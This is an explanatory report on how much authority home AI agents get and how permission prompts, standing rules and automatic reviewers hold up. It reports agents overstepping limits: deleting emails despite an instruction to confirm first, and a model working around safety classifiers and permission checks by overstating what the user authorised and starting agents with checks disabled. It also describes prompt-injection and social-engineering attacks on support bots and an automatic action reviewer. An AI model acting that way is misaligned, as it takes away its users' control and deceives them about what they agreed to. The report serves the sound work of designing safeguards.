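Zhang and colleagues suggest combining detectors with AI models, since the two got different cases right. A program that always chose correctly between their answers would have been right in 16 of the 17 cases, but nobody has built one. The study is very small, and it used models much weaker than the best now available. It is better evidence that usefulness should be measured alongside safety than it is for any particular failure rate.

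### When nobody is attacking

In 2026 a safety director at Meta found that an agent had deleted emails despite the director's instruction to confirm first. The director presumably knew the risks better than most users, but the written instruction probably failed because, unlike a confirmation prompt in the agent's app, it could not block the deletions.

The Guardian reported in September 2026 that Meta's Muse AI had given out a user's address. An agent can make this kind of mistake without permission to change settings or spend money, because it only has to know the address and be able to communicate with someone else. The disclosure can't be undone, whereas deleted emails can often be recovered for a few weeks.

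Anthropic has more systematic evidence from monitoring how its own staff use its models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses.

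According to Anthropic, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. That is reassuring about the model's aims, but it also shows how an agent can overreach while doing useful work. Suppose a household asks an agent to fix a faulty light, but the agent lacks permission to change the light's settings. If a file on the same computer contains an administrator's token, the agent might use it. The light would work again, and the household might not notice how the agent had fixed it.

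Overreach is becoming less common in at least some models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond its boundaries. The comparison comes from Anthropic's tests, which cover thousands of simulated scenarios. They are weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a house where three people have given it conflicting instructions over several months.

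### When a stranger simply asks

In June 2026, KrebsOnSecurity described how attackers had used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. The attackers could talk to the bot as any customer would, so they did not need to hide an instruction in an email or a web page.

A support bot does the same job as the Apple employee who gave Mat Honan's attacker a temporary password. But the bot may be available all day and talk to many people at once, so an attacker who fails can try again with a different story. The company, not the account owners, chose to give the bot authority over the accounts, so a household can be careful with its own agents and still be exposed to a company's.

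A home agent faces the same problem if people outside the household can talk to it. A visitor might speak to it in the hall, or a caller might speak to it if it answers the phone. Training a model to ignore instructions in emails and web pages does not solve this, because an outsider's words arrive where the agent expects its user's requests.

Newer models are not always better at handling such requests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it cannot verify. In Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests, which did not include the extra safeguards in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. Neither result comes from a home, but they suggest that resistance to planted instructions and resistance to persuasion can change in opposite directions.

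Checking identity with ordinary code is safer than letting the agent judge whether someone's story is convincing. For example, the home system could require a login from a known phone before anyone can add a user, so that a stranger who persuaded the agent still couldn't get in.

### How a small failure rate adds up

Under standing authority an agent may act thousands of times a year, so even a rare failure can become likely. If each action has the same probability *p* of going wrong, and one failure does not affect the next, the probability of at least one failure in *n* actions is:

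1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the probability that one action goes well. Raising it to the power *n* gives the probability that all *n* actions do.

If an agent takes 20 actions a day, or 7,300 a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the household has about a 52% chance of at least one failure during the year. The chance that every action goes well is 0.9999^7,300, or about 48%.

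The rate of one in 10,000, used here only as an illustration, is the upper limit Anthropic gave for the incidents with Mythos 5.1. A completion in an AI company differs from an action in a home, and many failures would be harmless. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Actions per day | One failure in 10,000 actions | One failure in 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.4% |
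| 20 | 52% | 7% |
| 100 | 97% | 31% |

To keep the yearly risk below 1% at 20 actions a day, the agent would have to fail no more than about once in 730,000 actions. Nobody has shown that a home agent is that reliable. A household can more easily reduce the number of actions that could do serious harm. If only one action a week involves the locks or a payment, the yearly risk from those actions is about 0.5%, even at the higher failure rate.

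Per-task authority helps in the same way. An agent given permission for a single job of 50 actions has about a 0.5% chance of a failure before its permission ends. Under standing authority, the chance of at least one failure keeps growing with each action for as long as the permission lasts.

### Why attacks do not follow the formula

Repeated attacks are not independent of one another, although the calculation treats them as if they were. If the attempts against Opus 4.5 had been independent, its failure rate of 4.7% for a single attempt would have risen to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This suggests that the model resisted some attacks almost every time, while others worked within a few attempts.

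Because the formula uses an average rate, its estimate can be too high or too low for an individual household. A family that nobody targets may go years without an attack, however many actions its agent takes, while one whose agent is vulnerable to a particular calendar invitation may suffer the same attack every time the agent reads the calendar.

Failures can also affect many homes at once, because households that use the same agent share its weaknesses. An attacker who finds wording that works can send it to all of them. Nassi and colleagues point out that reaching more victims takes almost no extra effort, since the attacker only has to send more invitations.

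An attacker can also choose which failure to cause. Most accidental failures would involve the things an agent does most often, such as setting a light to the wrong brightness. An attacker can instead try to make the agent open the windows when the calendar shows that the family is away. A low failure rate is therefore better evidence that an agent will avoid accidents than that it will withstand an attack. The harm an attacker can do still depends on which actions the household's permissions allow.

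Ordinary mistakes can cluster too. An agent that has misunderstood "when we leave" may turn off the heating every time one person goes out, even if someone else is still at home. A household could catch such a mistake by checking the agent's history after the first week, but that check would come too late to stop an attack that opens the windows once.

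## How carefully do people grant permissions?

The harm an agent can do depends on the permissions someone granted it, often in a hurry while trying to get something else done. Few researchers have studied how people grant permissions to agents, but many have studied how they grant them to phone apps. When an owner approves an app's request for access to the camera, contacts or location, the app usually gets standing authority. The most common mistake is over-granting, or giving a program more permission than its job needs.

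### Lists that few people read

Early Android phones showed a list of permissions when someone installed an app. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Android has since changed this, but the studies from that period are still useful because connecting an agent to a home often works the same way, with one approval in advance for a long list of powers.

For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 in person. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Since people tend to exaggerate how careful they are, the researchers also watched the interviewees install a coupon app, without mentioning permissions. Of the 24 they could assess, four looked at the permissions list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it existed. Three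 of those who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. They may have stopped because of approval fatigue, the decline in care that comes with answering many prompts, since about 90% of apps showed such a list.

Reading the list would not have helped most people much. The survey asked each person what three permissions allowed an app to do, and only eight of 302 people got all three right. The scoring was strict, since an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, but some of the errors were serious. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let the app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who knew it could place calls.

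The interviewees also had trouble working out what an app could not do. Only nine of the 25 correctly answered whether an app they used could send text messages, which was no better than guessing. One who got it wrong had some experience of writing Android apps. A user has to know that a separate permission for text messages exists to know that a list of permissions does not cover them. A household that lets an agent "control devices" has the same difficulty telling whether that includes the garage door.

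However, five of the 25 interviewees had paid attention to permissions at least sometimes and could explain most of those they saw. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could protect others by writing reviews. Reviews could work for agents too, although a reviewer cannot know which devices another household has connected.

### What apps did with the access

In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) studied how apps use permissions after a user accepts an app's permission list. They gave 36 people modified Android phones to use for a week and recorded every time an app used a permission. The phones logged 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75% of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, and 60% came when the screen was off.

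Most of these requests were harmless, such as checking for an internet connection. But apps obtained information about a person's location more than 4,600 times a day on average. Android showed its location icon for only 0.04% of location requests, because the icon appeared only when an app used the GPS sensor, and apps usually got the location in other ways.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used a sensitive permission. Participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. The most common reason was that the app did not seem to need the information. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

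These people had accepted the permissions when they installed the apps, yet they objected to a third of the uses they saw. People could be similarly surprised by how an agent uses its permissions. Someone who lets an agent read the door sensors to control the heating may not expect it to check them all night.

### Asking at the moment of use

iPhones already asked for permission when an app first tried to use something sensitive, such as the user's location. Android adopted a similar system in version 6.0. According to *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026), it did so because users had largely ignored the lists. The new prompts gave people more to go on. A map app that asks for the user's location when they search for a route has an obvious reason to do so.

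*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks as they used their own phones. A research app asked about their permission decisions just after they made them. Participants denied 16% of permission requests, and about half denied at least one.

People could give several reasons for each decision. When they denied a permission, the reasons were that they thought the app should not need it (about 41% of denials), expected the app to work without it (about 40%), or could always grant it later (about 40%). They usually granted a permission because they wanted a feature that required it (68% of grants). Other reasons for granting one were trust in the developer (32%), a belief that the app would not work otherwise (24%), and a wish to make the prompt go away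 (10%).

People granted some permissions reluctantly. In 10% of cases, they said right after granting a permission that they minded the app having it. At the end of the study, the researchers asked about access that apps on the person's phone already had, and in 29% of cases people were not at all comfortable with it. The researchers described this access more concretely than Android's prompt had, for example as an app seeing the user's pictures rather than as access to "storage". Some people had apparently not realised what they had agreed to.

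The denial rate of 16% is less than half the 35% that Wijesekera and colleagues found. People may have become more comfortable with granting permissions, but the two studies also asked different questions. Blocking a request in a survey has no consequences, while denying a real one may stop the app from working. A household should therefore not assume its members will be as cautious with a real agent as they say they would be.

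A much larger study found almost the same denial rate. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days. Participants denied 16.7% of about 36,000 permission requests, with rates ranging from 12% in the United States to 33% in Hong Kong. They denied 26.9% of unexpected requests and 12.2% of expected ones. This suggests that many people think about whether a request makes sense, even if they approve most requests.

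### Phone permissions now

Phones have since added options between permanent permission and refusal. Android 10 let users share their location with an app only while they were using it, and people in Cao and colleagues' study who had this option chose it for two thirds of the location permissions they granted. Android 11 added one-time permission for location, the microphone and the camera. Android can also withdraw permissions from apps that go unused.

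Android and iOS still ask the user the first time an app wants something sensitive, according to *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026). iOS requires the developer to give a reason in the prompt, but Android does not. Approving one permission may also grant more access than the user expects. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* investigates how apps on Android 16 can gain further permissions from the same group without a new prompt. Home Assistant's default connection has a similar weakness because it can also grow without a new decision.

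People still seldom review what they have granted. *PrivacyAssist* (2026) reports that 44.2% of participants in a test of a privacy tool said they were concerned about apps collecting sensitive data, but only 19.2% regularly checked app permissions. After trying the tool, 73.1% said they would cancel an installation if the tool warned them. But what people say they would do is weak evidence. In Felt and colleagues' 2011 survey, 57% of people said they had rejected an app over its permissions at least once, but only 20% of the interviewees could describe a case in detail.

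### Why one answer fits badly

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, people judge a flow of information by whether it fits the setting as well as by whether the information is secret. The fit depends on the situation, the recipient's role and the kind of information.

A family may tell a neighbour that it will be away for two weeks so that the neighbour can water the plants, but telling a stranger at the door the same thing would be a mistake. Similarly, an agent might need the dates to turn down the heating, but it should not include them in a reply to an unknown sender. Permission to read the calendar covers both uses, so the family cannot allow one and forbid the other with a single yes or no.

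The phone studies support this theory. In 2015, Wijesekera and colleagues found that people wanted to block 43% of requests from apps they couldn't see running, compared with 29% from apps they could. Asking for permission only on first use ignores this difference, because the answer given in one situation applies to all later ones.

### Predicting what people would choose

Asking every time would let people consider the circumstances of each request, but phones make far too many requests for that. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, tried to predict people's answers instead. They collected data from 131 people's phones over an average of 32 days. About once a day, the researchers prompted each person to say whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. People gave 4,224 answers, which did not affect the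 apps, and wanted to deny 60% of the requests.

The researchers used these answers to test how well asking on first use would have worked. They took each person's first answer about an app and a permission, applied it to later requests of the same kind, and found that the person disagreed 15.4% of the time.

They then trained a statistical model to predict each answer from the type of permission, the time of day, whether the app was visible, which app the person was using, and how often the person had refused similar requests. The model reduced the error rate to 7.8%. When they trained it on other people's answers and the person's own answers to 12 first-use prompts, the error rate fell to 3.2%.

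The average error rates hide a large difference between two groups. The 53% of participants whom the researchers called "Defaulters" allowed or denied nearly everything. The other 47%, the "Contextuals", varied their answers, depending partly on whether they could see the app. The table shows median error rates. The figure of about 20% follows from the researchers' statement that their method reduced the Contextuals' errors by 43% compared with asking on first use.

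| Method | Everyone | Contextuals | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything accepted at installation | 75% | 56% | 94% |
| Ask on first use | 15.4% | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Predict from setting and past answers | 7.8% | 24.6% | 0.8% |
| Predict after 12 first-use prompts | 3.2% | about 20% | near zero |

Prediction therefore works best for Defaulters, who hardly need it because a single rule would give them nearly the same result. For people who judge by the setting, about one prediction in five would still be wrong.

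The phones in this study recorded a sensitive request about every six seconds. Even a 3.2% error rate across all those requests would mean about 460 wrong decisions per person per day, although many would repeat the same mistake. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the model, which isn't a safe assumption for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

### Do the findings apply to agents?

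*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people make similar choices with agents. The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States, two of whom they later excluded, and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, participants decided whether the agent could share certain data with a tool, such as a travel booking service. They could answer yes or no for that occasion and have the agent ask next time, or choose "always share" or "never share". The last two are standing rules, which are choices made in advance to allow a kind of action, require the agent to ask each time, or forbid it.

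People chose "always share" in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment, 41.6% about the smart home and 22.2% about finance. Older people chose it less often, and people who were more familiar with AI chose it more often. Choices also varied with the source of the data. For travel tasks, people chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar but only 17.8% of those involving a cloud drive, which in these scenarios held documents such as passport scans.

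Almost all participants (97%) shared unnecessary data at least once, and nobody made the right choice every time. The researchers decided what each task needed, so some of these errors are debatable. Participants also left out data that tasks needed, especially sensitive data. They withheld their Social Security number in about 46% of cases where the task required it.

In five of the 20 scenarios, the agent asked for unnecessary data as well as what it needed. In the other 15, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once, but only 74.4% did in these five. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because people had fewer chances to choose "always share" in five scenarios than in 15. The change in refusals is more convincing, because the proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 78.8% despite there being fewer chances to choose it.

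People therefore seem to become more cautious when an agent asks for something it does not need, but only if they notice the mistake. The study was too short to show whether this caution lasts or whether people withdraw permissions they have already granted.

Wu and colleagues also built a system to predict people's standing rules. It combines a language model, which is given the person's earlier choices, with a method that finds other people who made similar choices. Streaming services recommend films in a similar way. The system's predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it made only its most confident predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of the decisions.

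These figures are less impressive because a program that always guessed "always share" would have been right about 69% of the time in the same test. Without a person's earlier choices, the system was right only 66.9% of the time. It improved by nearly 11 percentage points once it had choices from one to four scenarios. The test also left out every case in which the person wanted the agent to ask next time, and those may be the hardest to predict.

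The system was least accurate for the smart home, at 80.1%, mostly because it refused requests that people would have allowed. For payment details it was right only 59.1% of the time. It allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had said they would never permit. A household could reasonably let such a system answer questions about music preferences, but not about bank details.

A simple standing rule might work just as well for some of these decisions. For entertainment and the smart home, about 85% of people were willing to share either everything or nothing. For shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% were, so one rule for all of a household's financial data would not suit most people.

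A more basic limitation of prediction is that its accuracy measures how often it agrees with the user, not whether the agent needs the permission. If people grant more than agents need, a system that predicts their choices perfectly will do the same.

### Three reasons for over-granting

People may grant too much authority because they do not notice a permission, do not understand it, or accept the risk to get a task done, and each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

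Failure to notice was clearest with the old Android lists, which ten of 24 people did not know existed. Better wording can't help people who don't read it, but a narrow default protects them because they will get whatever the default is. Home Assistant's default connection therefore poses a greater risk to someone who clicks through the setup than to someone who compares the options. Starting with read-only access and making the user choose anything broader would be safer. A record of the agent's actions would also give people another chance to notice, if it is short enough to read.

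People who had given an app access to "storage" objected to it seeing their pictures because they had misunderstood the permission. Wu and colleagues found misunderstandings with agents too. When people wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they shared it about 78% of the time. The remedy is to describe a permission's consequences. "Can tell when nobody is home" is more informative than "can read device states", and stating a limit, such as "cannot open the garage", may be as useful as listing what the agent can do. Felt and colleagues similarly recommended that Android describe risks instead of technical resources.

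Explanations can also mislead. Cao and colleagues found that people denied 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those that did not. Better understanding may account for some of the difference, but a persuasive but false explanation could have the same effect. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which many of the stated purposes were wrong. *SCOPE* (2026) examined 600 apps to find out how developers use such explanations to influence people's decisions. An agent can write a plausible reason for any request, so the home system, not the agent, should describe the permission.

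Acceptance of risk is harder to address, because the person may have noticed and understood the request. When participants in Wu and colleagues' study correctly judged that a task did not need certain data, they still shared it about 38% of the time. Some may have trusted the agent more than their own judgement, and others may have thought the data harmless. Bhutani made a similar choice in the Home Assistant audit, knowing that the token carried administrative controls.

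More warnings are unlikely to change such decisions, which are sometimes sensible. A better remedy is to let people get the task done with less access. In Cao and colleagues' study, people would have preferred to make 24% of the permissions they granted temporary, and they were more likely to want this when they felt uncomfortable. An agent could ask for an hour of read-only access to carry out an audit, then request permission to change a particular setting. Keeping everything else working when someone refuses a permission also helps, because people often deny access when they know they can grant it later.

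These causes can be hard to tell apart in a real household. Someone who approves a request within a second may not have read it, or may have decided long ago that the agent is worth the risk. Asking them what they think the permission allows would distinguish these causes better than counting approvals.

### From information to action

Phone permissions mostly govern access to data and sensors, such as contacts, location and the microphone, though some allow actions such as sending text messages or making calls. An agent's permissions also govern actions that affect the house, the bank account and other people. Wu and colleagues studied only access to data, and note that actions need separate treatment.

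People may be more careful about actions than about data because the consequences are easier to imagine. Nearly everyone understands what it means to unlock the front door, but few know what a company could learn from their list of nearby Wi-Fi networks. The effects of actions are also easier to see afterwards. A family will notice a cold house sooner than it will notice that an app has copied its contacts. But it may notice too late if the agent has sent a payment or let someone in.

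The setting matters at least as much for actions as for data. The permission that lets an agent open the garage for a daughter who has just arrived home might also let it open the garage at three in the morning because of a message from an unknown number. A person who approves the permission after seeing the agent help the daughter has judged only that situation, just as a phone user judges a map app by the first route it finds.

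## Does asking for confirmation stop unwanted actions?

A family that cannot decide in advance whether an agent may open the garage could have it ask each time. Someone could approve a request when their daughter comes home and refuse one at three in the morning. Asking protects the house only if people refuse the requests they should, and in experiments they often approve such requests.

### One day with a simulated assistant

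In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through one day. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were part of the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

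Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants allowed or denied every action. In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, and participants decided only on the ten it was unsure about. In the third, participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five of the day's actions, such as adding a trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

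People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and those with model review blocked 53.9%. Standing rules blocked the least, 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Most actions the tasks required went ahead in all three designs.

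The standing rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision until the agent asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Sixteen of the 35 people in this group chose "ask" for all four categories. They were therefore asked to approve most overreach during the day, and they usually did. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

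Under model review, too, overreach actions went ahead only because participants approved them. The model had referred all seven to the participants.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when asked. The last column covers only those who had chosen "ask" for that kind of action.

| Overreach action | Approve everything | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
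| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, and many people would be glad of a call to the airport. But the pattern remains when the call is excluded, with people approving about 32% of the other overreach when they had to approve everything and 61% under standing rules. The public post is the most worrying case for a household because a burglar could learn from it that the house is empty. Between a fifth and a half of the people who saw the prompt approved the post.

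### Why did people with rules approve more?

The approval rates of 67% and 40% are not directly comparable. People who chose "never" for a category did not see its prompts, so the 67% partly leaves out the most cautious people. But that cannot explain the whole gap. Even with automatic decisions included, about 60% of all overreach went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% when people were asked to approve every action.

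Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, so approval fatigue is not an obvious explanation either. People may instead have felt they had already been careful when they set the rules. Yan's experiment cannot test this because the designs differed in several ways.

Some participants changed their minds. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them about similar actions in general terms. In 56 cases, a participant said the assistant should never take such an action, chose "ask" as the rule for that category, and later saw a prompt for the action. They approved it in 24. A particular $12 insurance policy may seem more reasonable than "an optional add-on", or people may find it easier to say yes to a request than to a hypothetical question.

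"Ask" was still a reasonable choice for people who did not know what would happen that day. Every attempt to access private information turned out to be overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, but only ten of the 35 chose it. In a real home, "never" would also block useful access, such as reading messages to find out when the plumber is coming.

The rules saved little time. Participants who used them spent an average of 129 seconds on decisions, including setup, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved everything, and the difference may be due to chance. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, since people set the rules only once.

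Participants reported feeling equally in control in all three designs, although the designs did not protect them equally. A household therefore cannot judge its safeguards by how much in control it feels. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising an agent on programming tasks, similarly distinguishes how carefully people think they have checked the work from whether they found and dealt with a defect the researchers planted.

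### How far the experiment applies to a home

The experiment was a simulation that took about 11 minutes, and nobody could lose money or have their own messages read. People might be more careful with their own bank account. But they may also pay less attention when almost every request is harmless, and in the experiment seven of the 18 actions were overreach, far more than a good agent would attempt.

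The four categories were also coarse. A participant could not allow messages to a roommate while forbidding public posts, because both counted as sending or publishing information. With more specific rules, participants might have chosen "ask" less often.

Yan assigned the first participants at random, but later added people only to the standing-rules group because it was smaller than the others. This could have distorted the comparison, so Yan repeated the analysis without the added participants. The gap between standing rules and per-action approval grew slightly, to 25.0 points, although only 16 people remained in the standing-rules group.

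In the experiment, when participants chose "never", the rule blocked all 31 overreach actions it covered, but it also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. A household gets reliable protection from a rule only if it accepts losing some useful actions.

### Approval fatigue in real use

Most evidence from real use concerns programmers, who have used agents heavily for longer than households have. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of the confirmation prompts they see, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% in its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

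If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To measure how often people miss dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

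This is unusually direct evidence of approval fatigue, but the 13.6% may understate how careful people are with their own work. The testers were not working on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it was explaining why its agent would ask for confirmation less often.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files or of weaknesses that would let them do so. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, because approving each action could mean answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do, and some reports involved both problems. People tend not to report sessions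 in which nothing goes wrong, so these numbers cannot show how often approval fails.

Programmers describe the same fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

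About 77% of the practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If people behave as they say, an agent that asks only about serious actions should get more attention for each prompt than one that also uses up their attention on minor actions, such as changing a light.

Attackers may learn to exploit approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear users down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. It also reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness.

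Confirmation prompts could work better or worse for households than for programmers. Most people understand a request to open the garage, while even a programmer may struggle to read a long command. A home agent may also need to ask only a few times a day. But programmers can usually restore earlier versions of their files, and they are at the computer when a prompt appears, whereas a parent may get one while cooking dinner. Yan's participants are closer to an ordinary household, and they approved 40% of overreaching actions even though they saw only 18 prompts, so fatigue is not the only problem.

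### Letting a model review actions

An agent's app can have a second model review each action instead of asking the user. Anthropic calls its version auto mode. In outline, it works like this:

1. **Simple cases.** Ordinary code lets through actions on a fixed list, such as reading a file, and those the user has specifically allowed.
2. **A quick check.** A model decides whether each remaining action might be dangerous. It leans towards blocking.
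3. **A slower check.** If the quick check flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully before deciding.
4. **After a block.** The agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the app returns to asking for approval.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the action the agent is attempting. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve the action, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection.

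In the test with 1,053 people, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked just under 90%, so adding a tired human to the automatic reviewer would have made little difference.

The reviewer is worse at catching overreach from real work. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 such actions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, a home agent taking 20 actions a day would be wrongly blocked about 29 times a year, which most families could tolerate.

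When the reviewer missed an action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history. Household requests are often just as vague, so a reviewer might treat "get the house ready for our holiday" as permission to cancel the grocery delivery. Anthropic found no fix for these misses whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and warns that the reviewer should not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

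Anthropic has since improved the reviewer through work with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, and the reviewer's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the reviewer, so the models themselves provided most of the protection in that test.

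Automatic review is no longer limited to programmers. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A household that connected Claude to Home Assistant because Claude asks before using a tool should check that Claude still asks.

Users who choose to be asked may still not get a prompt. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. Claude, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes treated the user as having already agreed, and in one case it created an email draft without requesting approval. An unwanted draft does little harm, but the user could stop this behaviour only by blocking the tool entirely.

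ChatGPT's chat mode, by contrast, asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve anything in advance. In its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, users could not set permissions at all. Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend either to prompt users very often or to rely on an automatic review that users cannot see or control. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

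### What a prompt should show

People can refuse a harmful action only if they can tell from the prompt that it is harmful, and many prompts show only the command the agent would run. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), by Wang, Li and Tian, a bare command on a single line is the most common kind of prompt in agents now in use.

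A home agent's confirmation prompt should describe the effect of the action and give any facts that should make someone hesitate. Instead of asking to "set cover.garage_1 to open", the agent could say, "Open the garage door. Nobody is home. The request came from an unknown number." For a message or a payment, the prompt should also include the recipient and any amount.

Even a clear confirmation request can omit the detail that would make the user refuse. Suppose a family asks an agent to send their house-sitter, Maria, the heating instructions but not the alarm code. The agent copies both into one document, then asks for approval to "send house notes to Maria". Maria is the right recipient and the family did want to send her something, but the request doesn't mention that the document includes the alarm code.

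*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on problems like this. Each of the 80 volunteers received 12 requests, half of them unsafe, and saw only one kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
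| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the house-sitter example, the last kind of prompt would quote the family's instruction and state that the document includes text copied from the alarm settings. The family would then decide whether including it broke the instruction.

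Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the problem depended on several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either kind of prompt.

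Better prompts also take time. At 33 seconds each, 20 a day would take about 11 minutes, and a family would soon stop reading them. So detailed prompts are practical only if the agent limits them to a few important actions.

A clear prompt can also mislead people if it is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of displaying what an agent had done. According to Hossain and colleagues, the display helped people find errors faster but also gave them false confidence. Hossain and colleagues therefore take the facts in their prompts from a record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account, and let the user open the evidence. This is another reason for the home system, not the agent, to describe a request.

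Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also show whether and how the user can undo the action. Deleting 40 photos is much less serious if they will stay in a recycle bin for a month. An irreversible action could carry a stronger warning or require a second confirmation.

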